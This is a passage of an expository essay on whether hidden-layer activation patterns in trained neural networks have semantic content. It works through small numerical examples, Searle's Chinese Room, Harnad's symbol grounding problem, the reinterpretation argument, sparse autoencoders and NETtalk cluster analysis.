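# Whether hidden-layer activation patterns can acquire semantic content from training

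## Hidden layers, training data and semantic content

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units joined by weighted connections. It gets its abilities from examples, through small changes to those weights, rather than from rules that a programmer writes. Connectionism is the attempt in cognitive science to explain intellectual abilities with such networks. One or more hidden layers lie between a network's input and its output. After training, the activity of a hidden layer often correlates with something in the training data. For example, vowels may produce one pattern of activity and consonants another. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether such a pattern means the thing it correlates with or merely occurs with it, as smoke occurs with fire.

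### How a hidden layer works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* sorts units into input units, which receive the data, output units, where the result appears, and hidden units in between. Each unit has an activation value, which is just a number. A hidden unit multiplies every incoming activation by the weight of the connection it arrives on, sums the products, usually adds a constant of its own, and passes the total through an activation function that keeps the result within a fixed range. For a whole layer at once this is

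h = f(Wx + b)

where x is the list of input activations, W is the table of weights (one row for each hidden unit), b is the list of constants and f is the activation function. The list of numbers h is the layer's activation pattern for that input.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes a network that classifies animals by characteristics such as having hooves, swimming and having fangs. Suppose a much smaller one, with invented weights, that has only those three inputs and two hidden units. A horse has hooves, can swim and lacks fangs, so x = (1, 1, 0). Let the first hidden unit have weights 2, −1 and −3 and the constant 0.5, and let the second have weights −1, 0.5 and 2 and the constant −0.5. Then:

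- first hidden unit: (2 × 1) + (−1 × 1) + (−3 × 0) + 0.5 = 1.5
- second hidden unit: (−1 × 1) + (0.5 × 1) + (2 × 0) − 0.5 = −1.0

A common choice for f is the sigmoid function, f(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns 1.5 into 0.82 and −1.0 into 0.27. The horse's activation pattern is therefore h = (0.82, 0.27). A dog swims and has fangs but no hooves, so x = (0, 1, 1), and the same arithmetic gives h = (0.03, 0.88).

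Training changes the weights. Suppose we add an output unit that should give 1 for a horse and 0 for anything else. Its weights from the first and second hidden units are 1 and −1, and its constant is 0. For the horse it gives 0.63, which is 0.37 too low. The older "delta rule" changes a weight by the product of a small learning rate, the error and the activation of the sending unit. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight from the first hidden unit grows by 0.5 × 0.37 × 0.82, or about 0.15.

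That rule can't be applied to the weights into the hidden layer, because nobody has specified what a hidden unit's activation should be. Backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams introduced to connectionists in 1986 as the generalized delta rule, solves this problem by calculating how much each hidden unit contributed to the error. For the first hidden unit, this is the output error (0.37), times the weight from the unit to the output (1), times the slope of the activation function at the unit's current value (0.15), or about 0.055. Each weight into that unit then changes by the learning rate times 0.055 times the input on that connection. After one such correction to every weight and constant, the same horse produces the pattern (0.83, 0.25) and an output of 0.71. Training repeats this step over the whole set of examples, often many thousands of times.

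Without a hidden layer, a simple feed-forward network cannot compute even "p or q but not both", whatever its weights, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Hidden layers matter to the question of meaning because the trainer chooses the input code and the desired output, but the hidden activations result from the weight changes made in training. The classic case is NETtalk, a network that Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained in 1987 to turn English text into speech sounds. Analysis of its hidden layer found one characteristic pattern for vowels and another for consonants, each spread across all the hidden units rather than confined to a single unit.

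Today's language models are mostly transformers, which have many layers and a more complicated way of passing information between them. Millière and Buckner (2026) describe the process in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and maps each token to a vector, a list of numbers. At every layer, the attention mechanism updates each token's vector with a weighted combination of information from other tokens, so that in "The student chose the class because it was easy" the vector for "it" can take up information from "class". One input therefore yields many activation patterns. A ten-token sentence in a forty-layer model gives four hundred vectors, counting one per token per layer, and anyone who claims that the model represents something has to say which of these vectors represent it.

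Such a model is first trained on next-token prediction. It computes a probability for each possible next token given the tokens before it, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), and training adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Later stages train the model further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked. The next-token objective does not by itself show whether the hidden layers are about anything more than tokens, so answering that question requires examining the trained network. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference from this objective to the conclusion that a language model only predicts tokens and that its hidden layers can be about nothing else. The inference confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does.

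### What it is for a pattern to have content

A state has semantic content ("content" for short) when it is about something and can be correct or incorrect about it. The belief that it is raining is correct if it is raining and incorrect otherwise. Wet pavement also correlates with rain, often very reliably, but if somebody hoses down the street on a dry day, the wet pavement is not incorrect. Millière and Buckner hold that this capacity for error distinguishes a representation from a mere causal effect or a reflex. They also note that machine learning researchers often call any activation pattern that correlates with an input feature a "representation". So an engineer and a philosopher who both say that a layer "represents vowels" may be making different claims.

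The difference matters in the horse network because a cow also has hooves, can swim and lacks fangs, so it produces the same input as a horse and the same pattern, (0.82, 0.27). The network has misrepresented the cow if that pattern means *horse*, but has made no error if it means *hoofed swimmer without fangs*. The arithmetic is compatible with both descriptions, so we need a theory of content to choose between them or to conclude that the pattern means neither.

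Such a theory has to distinguish a content from its vehicle, the physical or mathematical item that carries it, as ink carries a word. The same content can have many vehicles. Searle (1980) notes in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that the same belief can have an indefinite number of expressions in different linguistic systems. The same vehicle can also carry different contents. The numbers (0.82, 0.27) might turn up in a network that screens loan applications, where they would have nothing to do with horses. Identifying a vehicle is therefore a different task from determining its content, and in a neural network it is open to dispute what the vehicles are. The candidates include a single unit and the pattern across a whole layer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Nicholas Shea argued in 2007 for a more abstract candidate, the relations between the regions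 into which a network's patterns cluster.

Content can be derived or original. The words in a book have derived content because they are about something only in virtue of how readers and writers take them. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, calls such meaning parasitic on the meanings in our heads. Original content, which Harnad calls intrinsic, is content that a state has without any interpreter. In the horse network, the first input unit stands for hooves only because a programmer decided it should, so its content is derived. The hidden patterns are harder to classify because nobody decided what they should stand for. They might have original content acquired in training, some meaning passed on from the data, or no content until a researcher labels them.

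In Harnad's view, a causal link to the world does not settle this either. A camera image is closely tied to its object, because light from the object produced it, but he holds that the image does not itself mean the object. People can interpret the image as standing for the object, and its content is then derived from their interpretation.

Saying that an activation pattern has content is a much weaker claim than saying that the network understands anything or is conscious. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière defend the view that some language models have states with intrinsic meaning. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), they take no position on whether the models understand language or have any mental properties. That essay treats this separation as an assumption, which is fair, since not everyone accepts it. Searle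 defines intentionality, the way a state is about something, as a feature of certain mental states, which leaves little room for original content in a thing without a mind. Harnad, however, thinks that a system's symbols could have intrinsic meaning without any guarantee of subjective meaning. If the separation holds, evidence that a hidden layer has content is not evidence that the network is conscious, and doubting that machines can be conscious is no reason to deny that their hidden layers have content.

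### The Chinese Room and the symbol grounding problem

Searle's paper raised a lasting problem about where a machine's meanings come from. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and an English rulebook for matching Chinese characters to one another by shape alone. He does not know that the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions about it, and the characters he hands back answers. With practice, his answers become indistinguishable from those of a native speaker. He still understands no Chinese, although he does everything a computer running the program would do. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, that the symbols in a computer have "only a syntax but no semantics", and that any meaning they appear to have lies in the minds of programmers and users.

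Searle collected the replies he had met with and answered them. To the suggestion that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese, he answers that the man could memorize the rules, do the work in his head and still understand nothing. Another reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and moving limbs, so that its symbols have causes and effects in the world. Searle answers that some of the characters reaching the man might come from a camera without his knowing it, and that he would be no wiser for that. (He has a separate answer for programs that simulate the neurons of a brain.)

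The thought experiment's implications for content are less clear than its implications for understanding. It concerns what the man understands, and concluding that no state in the room is about anything requires a further premise. Christiansen and Chater (1993), in *Symbol Grounding*, leave aside whether the argument is valid and accept its conclusion about symbols on other grounds. They argue that the symbols in a symbol system have an arbitrary make-up by definition, so their meaning does not lie inside them. In their view, this fits well with externalism, the doctrine that meaning depends on the relation between a system and its environment.

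Harnad illustrates the difficulty with a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, an example that does not depend on whether anyone in a room understands Chinese characters. Someone trying to learn Chinese from the dictionary would find that every entry leads only to more characters, and would never reach the meaning of any of them. A person who already has a language might manage it with difficulty, as cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts by drawing on a first language and on experience of the world. Harnad thinks it would be impossible for someone with no first language, even with access to the entire body of Chinese literature. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols can get their meaning from anything other than more symbols.

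Harnad did not think that neural networks had the symbol grounding problem, as long as they were not meant to be symbol systems. In his own solution, they learn to identify categories of objects from sensory input. A language model is instead trained on text, which Harnad thought would not help, even in very large amounts. Coelho Mollo and Millière use the term "Vector Grounding Problem" for the analogous question about networks that compute over vectors instead of symbols.

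### The requirement and the tests

According to Harnad, the standard reply to his symbol grounding problem, which he associates with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, is that symbols get their meaning when the system is connected to the world "in the right way". He objects that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem of cognition. This is a good objection to anyone who leaves the phrase unexplained, but philosophers had already done a good deal of work to explain it. Christiansen and Chater argue that symbol grounding is a new name for the philosophers' older problem of how a system's basic states come to refer.

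Applied to hidden layers, the reply implies that an association gives an activation pattern content only if it is rich enough and of the appropriate kind. An association here is any regular relation that training sets up between the pattern and something outside the network. It is richer the more it preserves of a subject's structure. To be of the appropriate kind, it must meet further conditions, on which theories show some agreement. According to Millière and Buckner, naturalistic theories, which try to explain content in terms acceptable to natural science, have converged on two conditions: the state must reliably carry information about what it represents, and that information must guide what the system does. To allow for misrepresentation, such theories usually add that the state must have the function of carrying that information, for instance because a learning process selected it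 for that purpose.

In practice, this means seven tests. Theories differ over how many a pattern must pass to have semantic content. A theory on which a state means whatever it regularly occurs with would require only the first two.

1. Find the pattern. Which layer is it in, at which token, and is it a single unit, a whole vector or a cluster of vectors?
2. Measure the association. How reliably does the pattern occur with the property, including on inputs that the training data did not contain?
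3. Judge its richness. Telling horses from dogs preserves one distinction among animals. Do the relations among the network's patterns match the relations among the animals more widely?
4. Look at its history. Did training shape the pattern because it went with the property, so that there is now something the pattern ought to do and can fail to do?
5. Trace its route to the world. A programmer's code stands between the horse and the hidden layer of the small network above, and for a language model it is human writing that stands between.
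6. Establish its use. If an experimenter alters the pattern, does the output change in the way that its supposed content would lead one to expect?
7. Decide which property it is about. Where several properties always came together in training, as being a horse and being a hoofed swimmer without fangs might have done, what makes the pattern about one of them and not the other?

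## The connectionist claim and the charge that it asks too little

In the late 1980s, several connectionists thought that learning could give a network's internal states a meaning that no programmer had assigned to them. Cottrell (1987), in *Toward Connectionist Semantics*, described networks as "self-organizing systems that learn to represent the important features of their environment". Bechtel (1989), in *Connectionism and Intentionality*, argued that connectionism had a better chance than symbolic cognitive science of explaining how mental states can be about things. He thought that symbols are arbitrary and that having a sensor trigger the right one would not make up for this, partly because such a process ignores how mental states depend on context. A network, however, produces its patterns through learned weights, and these patterns can be much more closely connected to the things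 they represent.

The philosopher Andy Clark made the related point in *Associative Engines* (1993) that a trained network tends to have similar states for similar things. Words do not work this way, since "cat" looks more like "cap" than like "kitten".

### A network that learns which things are alike

A small network that David Rumelhart introduced in 1990 illustrates the optimists' view. Rogers and McClelland (2003) used a slightly adapted version in *Semantic Cognition* to model how people acquire general knowledge and lose it in dementia. Eight input units stand for items: pine, oak, rose, daisy, robin, canary, sunfish and salmon. Four more stand for the relations "is a", "is", "can" and "has". The 36 output units stand for attributes such as *bird*, *yellow*, *fly* and *wings*.

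Two hidden layers lie between the input and the output. The item units feed the first, which Rogers and McClelland call the Representation layer. The second receives input from the Representation layer and the relation units, and feeds the output. To find out what a canary can do, we set the canary unit and the "can" unit to 1 and all the other inputs to 0. The correct output is 1 for *grow*, *move*, *fly* and *sing*, and 0 for the other 32 attributes.

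Eight items and four relations made 32 training examples. The weights started at random values. In each pass through the training set (an "epoch"), the network received all 32 examples in random order, and backpropagation adjusted the weights slightly after each one. Training continued until every output was within 0.1 of its target, which usually took about 3,500 epochs, or 112,000 adjustments.

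Before training, the network has no information about which items are alike. The canary input differs from the robin input exactly as much as it differs from the oak input, because each item has a single unit of its own. With only the canary unit on, the activation pattern in the Representation layer is

r = f(w + b)

where w is the list of weights leading from the canary unit to the units of that layer, and f and b are as before. The patterns for all eight items start out much alike, with slight random differences. As training goes on, items with few attributes in common, such as the canary and the oak, move apart, while the canary and the robin stay close together because they need nearly the same outputs.

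Rogers and McClelland describe the weights from the item units as encoding similarities among "a set of otherwise arbitrary markers". In their view, the patterns in the Representation layer capture which items resemble one another, and recovering the items' attributes requires the rest of the network. They do not think that a single unit in that layer stands for a property such as having wings.

The learned similarities also support inferences about new items. Rumelhart added a sparrow, with only the information that it is a bird. He kept the trained weights fixed and adjusted the activation pattern in the Representation layer, step by step, until the pattern and the "is a" unit together activated *bird*. He then combined this pattern with each of the other relations. The network strongly activated what robins and canaries share, including *wings*, *feathers* and *fly*, and partly activated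 *red* and *sing*, each true of only one of them. A connectionist could plausibly say that the network had learned a representation of birds.

### The reinterpretation argument

Christiansen and Chater accept that hidden patterns mirror the structure of a network's input in interesting ways. They object that the input is itself a set of representations that the programmer chose. The hidden patterns are therefore non-arbitrary only in relation to the structure of the input codes, not to the things in the world that the codes are supposed to stand for. Such codes are usually abstract and already structured, so we can always reinterpret them, and the supposed content of the hidden patterns will change accordingly. They conclude that the internal states of the networks of their day were no more "grounded" than those of symbol systems.

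The Rumelhart network makes this easy to check. Imagine a repair firm with eight employees: Ada, Ben, Cora, Dev, Eva, Finn, Gita and Hugo. Give their names to the eight item units, in the order in which the items appear above, so that the canary unit becomes the Finn unit. Relabel "is a" as "works as" and "can" as "may", and leave "is" and "has" alone. Then relabel the outputs. Some of the new labels are:

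| Old label | True of | New label | True of |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal | robin, canary, sunfish, salmon | field worker | Eva, Finn, Gita, Hugo |
| bird | robin, canary | electrician | Eva, Finn |
| yellow | daisy, canary, sunfish | based in Leeds | Dev, Finn, Gita |
| grow | all eight | enter the depot | all eight |
| move | robin, canary, sunfish, salmon | drive a van | Eva, Finn, Gita, Hugo |
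| fly | robin, canary | rewire a house | Eva, Finn |
| sing | canary | train apprentices | Finn |
| leaves | oak, rose, daisy | a parking space | Ben, Cora, Dev |

We can treat the remaining outputs in the same way, since we can make up the facts about the firm. The example that once meant that a canary can grow, move, fly and sing now means that Finn may enter the depot, drive a van, rewire a house and train apprentices.

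None of the numbers has changed. The input still has a 1 on the sixth item unit and a 1 on the same relation unit. The weights from that item unit are the same, so r = f(w + b) gives the same activation pattern. The outputs and targets are also the same, so the errors are too. Backpropagation calculates each correction from these numbers alone. If the programmer had been thinking of the repair firm all along, with a newly hired electrician in place of the sparrow, and had started with the same random weights and the same order of examples, training would have produced exactly the same network after the same number of epochs.

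The relabelling applies to the learning as well as to the patterns it produces, so it doesn't help to say that the network learned those patterns rather than having them assigned by a programmer.

Even without a firm invented to fit it, the network comes very close to having a second reading within natural history. If we remove the output unit for *sing*, we can exchange the labels *robin* with *salmon*, *canary* with *sunfish*, *bird* with *fish*, *fly* with *swim*, *wings* with *gills*, and *feathers* with *scales*, and all 32 training examples remain true. (The colours need no exchange, because the robin and the salmon are both red, and the canary and the sunfish are both yellow.) The pattern we took to be about robins could then equally well be about salmon. In the full network, the table of correct outputs has 288 entries, and only the entry recording that canaries sing prevents the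 exchange.

The network's labels have changed. Rumelhart used the units to represent the parts of propositions, with "canary" as the subject and "can" as the relation. Rogers and McClelland take the item unit to stand for a canary that someone encounters, rather than the name "canary", and the relation units to stand for the situations in which someone encounters it, such as watching what it does. This reinterpretation didn't require changing any weights.

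A connectionist could reply that interpretation is a job for philosophers, and that the network works the same whatever we say about it. Christiansen and Chater think this concedes too much. Unless we can ascribe meanings to a network's states, we have no reason to describe it as processing information. It would just pass through a sequence of states, and we would interpret only its inputs and outputs, "and those by fiat". Anyone who calls a hidden pattern a representation therefore relies on some theory of meaning, stated or not.

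### How far the argument reaches

The relabelling shows that the network's internal structure and the numbers used in its training do not settle what its patterns are about, but it doesn't show that they are about nothing. If someone replaced the degrees on a thermometer with the names of the months, the mercury would still rise and fall with the temperature. If content depends on such relations between a system and its surroundings, a new label doesn't create new content, and the possibility of relabelling is no evidence that the old content was missing. Christiansen and Chater are sympathetic to externalism, so they should accept this.

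In the Rumelhart network, there isn't much of a relation to appeal to. No canary ever affected the canary unit. Like the hooves unit in the horse network, it stands for its subject only because somebody decided that it should. The argument is therefore strong against networks whose only connection to their subject is such a decision, including most of the networks that connectionists were discussing in 1993, but it has to be made again for other networks.

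The argument is also about the kind of association and has little to do with how rich it is. Adding thousands of items and attributes to the network would make it harder to find another subject that fits, but every unit would still get its connection to the subject in the same way.

Harnad (1993), in *Symbol Grounding is an Empirical Problem*, accepts the charge against purely connectionist models and puts it more strongly. In his view, such a network has only a correlation between its internal states and another set of symbols, the input, and it's not clear that the network itself has any symbols to ground.

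Harnad disagrees, however, about what the underlying problem is. In a 1992 paper, Christiansen and Chater had described it as the "possibility of an externally imposed arbitrary re-interpretation of the representational primitives". *Dynamic Symbol Grounding, State Construction and the Problem of Teleology* similarly asks how a program could use symbols "which are not arbitrarily interpretable". Harnad answers that the problem would remain even if a system provably had only one possible interpretation, because that interpretation would still come from an interpreter.

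I think the case of the singing canary, run in reverse, supports him. Adding the output unit for *sing* rules out swapping birds and fish, but it would be very odd to say that this one unit made patterns that had been about nothing come to be about birds. So a system can resist reinterpretation and still lack original content. Relabelling remains a useful check on claims about content. If all the facts cited for a claim still hold after the relabelling, they are not enough to establish it.

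### Networks fed by sensors

An obvious reply is to connect the network to a sensor, so that the programmer no longer chooses the input code. Harnad's own solution to the symbol grounding problem works this way, using a hybrid model with a network between the sensor and the symbols.

The model starts with "iconic" representations, which are analog copies of the projections that objects cast on a sensory surface, such as the shapes horses cast on the retina. A system can compare two of these copies to tell whether the inputs differ and by how much. It can't use them to identify something as a horse, because they are too numerous and blend into one another. Identification requires a "categorical" representation, which keeps only the invariant features that reliably distinguish horses from the things one might confuse with them. A network can learn these features from examples, with feedback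 about the correct name, and so connect the arbitrary symbol "horse" to horses.

The system can then combine names to define new ones. If it has learned "horse" and "stripes" from sensory input, it can define "zebra" as "horse" and "stripes", and could in principle identify a zebra the first time it saw one. In *Grounding Symbols in the Analog World with Neural Nets*, Harnad (1993) argues that a symbol system connected to the world through sensors and networks in this way would not be subject to Searle's Chinese Room argument.

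Harnad's hybrid model does not support the claim that hidden patterns have content, because he assigns no semantic content to the network's distributed representations and regards them as mere detectors of sensory invariants. He thinks that a network that names objects correctly, even with real sensors, is only a "static sensory classifying device". He wants a robot whose verbal and physical abilities are indistinguishable from a person's. He bets that such a robot would have intrinsic meanings, but allows that it might not.

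He denies content to the network because a name such as "horse", produced whenever a horse is present, doesn't yet combine with other names to form propositions. We have no grounds for translating it as "This is a horse", because nothing in the response corresponds to "this" or "is". That is a good reason not to credit the network with a sentence, but a weaker one for denying it content altogether, since a state could be correct or incorrect about something without having any grammar.

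Sensors make a difference to the reinterpretation argument. In 1988 Gorman and Sejnowski trained a network to distinguish sonar echoes from a metal cylinder and from a rock of similar shape. The best networks correctly classified about 90% of 104 echoes not used in training. We could relabel the inputs as rainfall figures, and the arithmetic would stay the same, as it did for the repair firm. But the inputs got their values from sound that had bounced off a cylinder or a rock, and relabelling them would not change that. The rainfall reading is therefore wrong on any theory that makes content depend on such causes.

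However, the sonar network was not the kind of case Christiansen and Chater were asking for. They remarked that few experiments had used sensory data that the programmer had not already processed, and that those few had usually failed. Gorman and Sejnowski processed each echo into 60 numbers between 0 and 1, which gave the energy in different frequency bands.

The processing would be a serious objection only if the researchers had used it to build in the distinction that the network was supposed to find. Each of the 60 numbers still varies with the physical echo, unlike a canary unit that somebody switches on by hand, and the human ear also separates sound into frequencies before any signal reaches the brain.

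Later image-trained networks largely remove the worry for systems that learn from sensory data, although the remark about failure was fair in 1993. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained a network on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. They resized and cropped the photographs and subtracted the average value of each pixel, but did little else to the input. The network's five best guesses missed the correct category for about 15% of the test images, compared with about 26% for the runner-up in that year's competition.

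People still supplied the category labels for those photographs, but this is less damaging than a hand-chosen input code. The label "zebra" is arbitrary, like the English word, but someone attached it to a photograph because there was a zebra in it. The output unit is therefore related to zebras by more than a programmer's choice of name, although the relation depends on a person who could already recognize zebras.

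A sensor also leaves it unclear whether the hidden patterns represent an object, the signal it returns or the input values. In the sonar network, the patterns correlated with a metal cylinder, a type of echo and a distribution of energy across 60 bands. The training echoes came from a cylinder, not a mine, although popular accounts often describe the network as telling mines from rocks. Knowing that the input came from a real sensor lets us reject the rainfall figures, but it doesn't tell us which of these other descriptions is right.

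Christiansen and Chater have a more general objection to the reply. They class Harnad's model as a correlational semantics, along with Skinner's behaviourist account of language and Dretske's information-based theory of content, because in all three a state gets its meaning from whatever it systematically occurs with. Adding a sensor improves the correlation but doesn't change the type of theory. The theory would still have to explain how a state can be mistaken, and they argue that it cannot do this by fixing the content during learning. It would also have to explain how there can be concepts of things that do not exist, such as unicorns.

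They also question whether the invariants exist. Much of the psychological research they cite suggests that human categories, even the category of birds, are graded and unstable. One study found that infants group objects by use and function instead of by perceptual features. This is a problem for Harnad's model, which is meant to explain how people categorize. It is less of a problem for the claim that a hidden pattern in an image-trained network is about zebras, since the network can classify photographs using features that are reliable but not invariant. Such a feature will sometimes be present when there is no zebra, though, and anyone who makes the claim then has to explain why the pattern is wrong about a zebra instead of right about the feature.

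## Finding the pattern and measuring what it goes with

Anyone who claims that part of a trained network is about zebras has to say which part it is and how closely its activity goes with zebras. Researchers who study the insides of language models usually talk about "features". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that this word sometimes means a component of the network, such as a unit, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. The component could be a vehicle that carries content, and the property could be the content it carries. Someone who reports a "zebra feature" may therefore have identified a component, or may only have shown that the network somehow responds to zebras.

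### Units, patterns, clusters and directions

The horse network is big enough to illustrate the main candidates for the vehicle. Add a goldfish, which swims but has neither hooves nor fangs, so that x = (0, 1, 0). The hidden layer then gives these values:

| Animal | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| goldfish | 0.38 | 0.50 | −0.12 |
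| dog | 0.03 | 0.88 | −0.85 |

The simplest vehicle for content would be a single unit. Early work on image classifiers suggested that individual units encoded visual properties such as red or a vertical edge. Such claims are easy to check by looking at which inputs activate the unit. But what a unit responds to often has no simple description. The first hidden unit here responds to hooves, but less strongly if the animal swims and much less strongly if it has fangs, and no ordinary word describes that combination. Williams and colleagues note that the obvious parts of larger networks, including their units, often don't correspond to any meaningful role.

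A whole activation pattern, such as (0.82, 0.27), is exactly what the next layer receives, but it's too specific. If the inputs were photographs, two zebras would almost never produce the same pattern, and a pattern that occurs only once can't explain why the network treats different zebras alike.

In *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, Shea (2007) urged theorists to be explicit about what kind of thing bears content in a network. He proposed that clusters of activation patterns do, and used this proposal to defend the view that connectionist networks have representations. Each pattern in a layer with n units can be treated as a point in an n-dimensional space, and training often gathers the points for similar examples into clusters. Patterns in the same cluster tend to have similar effects, because a small difference between two patterns makes only a small difference to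 what the next layer receives, unless the weights are very large. The network therefore treats a new example that lands in an existing cluster the same way as the training examples there. If that treatment keeps turning out to be correct, the natural explanation is that the new examples share some relevant property with the old ones, and this property is a good candidate for the cluster's content.

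A direction is a fixed set of weights used to sum the units' activations. The last column of the table, for example, uses weights of 1 and −1. The horse network's output unit has the same weights, so it responds only to a pattern's position along this direction. It would respond identically to (0.60, 0.05) and the horse's pattern, since the difference between the two activations is 0.55 in both cases. A direction can therefore be a vehicle for something that comes in degrees, unlike membership in a cluster, which is all or nothing.

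Directions also help explain how a layer could represent more properties than it has units. Many researchers now suspect that networks encode features "in superposition", as directions that are almost at right angles to one another. For example, a layer of two units whose activations can be negative could represent three properties with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first property is present, the layer's pattern is (1, 0). Multiplying this pattern by each direction, number by number, and adding the products gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only the first property has a positive reading. If the first two are present together, the pattern is their sum, (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so only those two have positive readings. If all three are present, the pattern is (0, 0) and every reading is zero. The scheme therefore works only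 when few of the properties occur together. In a layer with thousands of units, the directions can be much closer to right angles, so they interfere with one another less.

### Sparse autoencoders and the choice of vehicle

If features are directions spread over many units, nobody can find them by inspecting the units one at a time. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find them. Its input is an activation pattern h from the network under study, and its task is to reproduce h after passing it through a much wider hidden layer, z, in which most units must stay at zero. A common version is

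z = max(0, Vh + c)

ĥ = Dz + d

where V and D are tables of weights, c and d are lists of constants, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training reduces |h − ĥ|² + λΣzᵢ, which is the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on activity in z. Each unit of z contributes one direction to the reconstruction, namely its column in D. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate the unit and give it a name, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge".

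The features an autoencoder finds depend partly on the researchers' choices, such as the width of z and the size of the penalty λ. A narrow autoencoder might yield one feature for birds, while a wider one yields separate features for songbirds, seabirds and birds of prey. This is called "feature splitting", and Williams and colleagues say researchers have no principled way to choose between the results. They also think the search for a single true decomposition may be a mistake. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the real mechanism. Similarly, different ways of dividing a network may suit different purposes, such as controlling its outputs or understanding how it generalizes.

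This is sensible advice for explaining networks, but it raises a difficulty for original content, because if researchers' purposes determine what the vehicles are, then what a network represents seems to depend on an interpreter. The biological comparison suggests a reply. A physiologist's interests may determine whether she studies the heart or its cells, but they don't create either. An autoencoder's feature could likewise exist in the network whether or not anyone looks for it, provided that the network's later operations are sensitive to it. An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct patterns can't establish that they are, because its objective doesn't depend on what the rest of the network does.

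Sensitivity of this kind is central to Mallory's *Formats of representation in large language models* (2026). Mallory assumes that training can give networks representations and argues that these have more than one kind of vehicle and more than one format. In a transformer, some content belongs to directions, but some belongs to the distances between activation patterns, because an attention head computes with relations between patterns. To set how much information the vector for "it" takes from the vector for "class", the head transforms both vectors, multiplies the results number by number and adds up the products. The more the transformed vectors point the same way, the higher the sum. Mallory also distinguishes the content of the patterns, which pass through the network and change with each input, from content stored in the weights.

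Some vehicles in a language model have the format of mere names. A token's code number need not be meaningfully related to what the token is about, just as a footballer's jersey number doesn't indicate skill. In other cases, the relations among the vehicles mirror relations among the things they represent, which Mallory calls an analogue structure. He uses "structural representation" only when the network also computes with those relations. On his view, recurrent networks lack structural representations because they compress their information into one hidden pattern and have no operation that compares two patterns.

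Mallory's criterion applies to Shea's clusters. The horse network never measures the distance between its patterns for a horse and for a dog, so on this criterion that distance does not represent how different the animals are. The cluster can still be a vehicle, because closeness gives patterns similar effects even if nothing in the network measures it.

### Cluster analysis of NETtalk

The usual distance between two patterns u and v is the Euclidean distance, √Σ(uᵢ − vᵢ)². In the horse network it is 0.50 between the horse and the goldfish, 0.52 between the goldfish and the dog, and 1.00 between the horse and the dog. Hierarchical clustering joins the closest pair, here the horse and the goldfish, into a single group and then repeats the step. Under complete linkage, the distance between two groups is the largest distance between a member of one and a member of the other, so the dog joins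 at 1.00.

The tree groups the horse with the goldfish and leaves the dog on its own, although the goldfish is almost as close to the dog as it is to the horse. Hierarchical clustering produces a tree from any set of patterns, even random ones. A tree is therefore evidence of an association only if its branches match a distinction that wasn't used to build it.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, applied complete-linkage clustering to NETtalk. The network received seven letters of text at a time and had to produce the sound of the middle one. It had 203 input units, 80 hidden units and 26 output units. Each of the seven positions had 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries. Twenty-one of the output units stood for features of articulation, such as voicing, and five for stress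 and syllable boundaries. The network they analysed had reached 95% accuracy on the 1,000 most common English words. A version with 120 hidden units reached 98% on those words and, without further training, got 77% of the sounds right across a dictionary of 20,012 words, so it had done more than memorize its training set.

On average, about a fifth of the hidden units were highly active for each input. One unit responded only to vowels, but most were involved in more than one regularity. For the cluster analysis, Sejnowski and Rosenberg averaged the hidden patterns over all occurrences of each letter-sound pairing, such as "c" pronounced as in "cat". This gave 79 vectors of 80 numbers each.

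The tree for these vectors completely separated vowels from consonants. Vowel pairings grouped mainly by letter, while consonant pairings grouped more by similarity of sound. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks with different random starting weights. The trained weights were completely different, but the trees were the same apart from some details. Sejnowski and Rosenberg could find patterns of activity with the same function in different networks, but they couldn't find individual units that matched in this way. This is good evidence for choosing something larger than a unit as the vehicle.

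The result is weaker evidence that the network discovered vowels for itself. Thornton (1994), in *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation*, writes that it was newsworthy because nobody had given the network such distinctions in advance. But the target outputs came close to supplying them. Nearly every vowel's target included a vowel height (high, medium or low), nearly every consonant's target lacked one, and the stress marks went with vowels. We should expect training on those targets to separate vowels from consonants in the layer that feeds the output. The finer grouping of vowels by letter is more informative about the hidden layer, because the output code doesn't represent spelling.

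### Elman's networks and Thornton's warning

Jeffrey Elman's networks had no such help from the output code. They are recurrent, which means that a set of "context units" keeps a copy of the hidden layer's last pattern and feeds it back in with the next word:

hₜ = f(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b)

Here xₜ is the current word, hₜ₋₁ is the previous hidden pattern, U is the table of weights from the context units, and the other symbols are as before. Elman (1991), in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, summarizes an experiment he had published the year before, in which such a network read sentences of two or three words and was trained only to predict each next word. Each word had its own input unit, like the items in the Rumelhart network. Yet the hidden patterns fell into groups that separated nouns from verbs, animate nouns from inanimate ones, and humans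 from animals.

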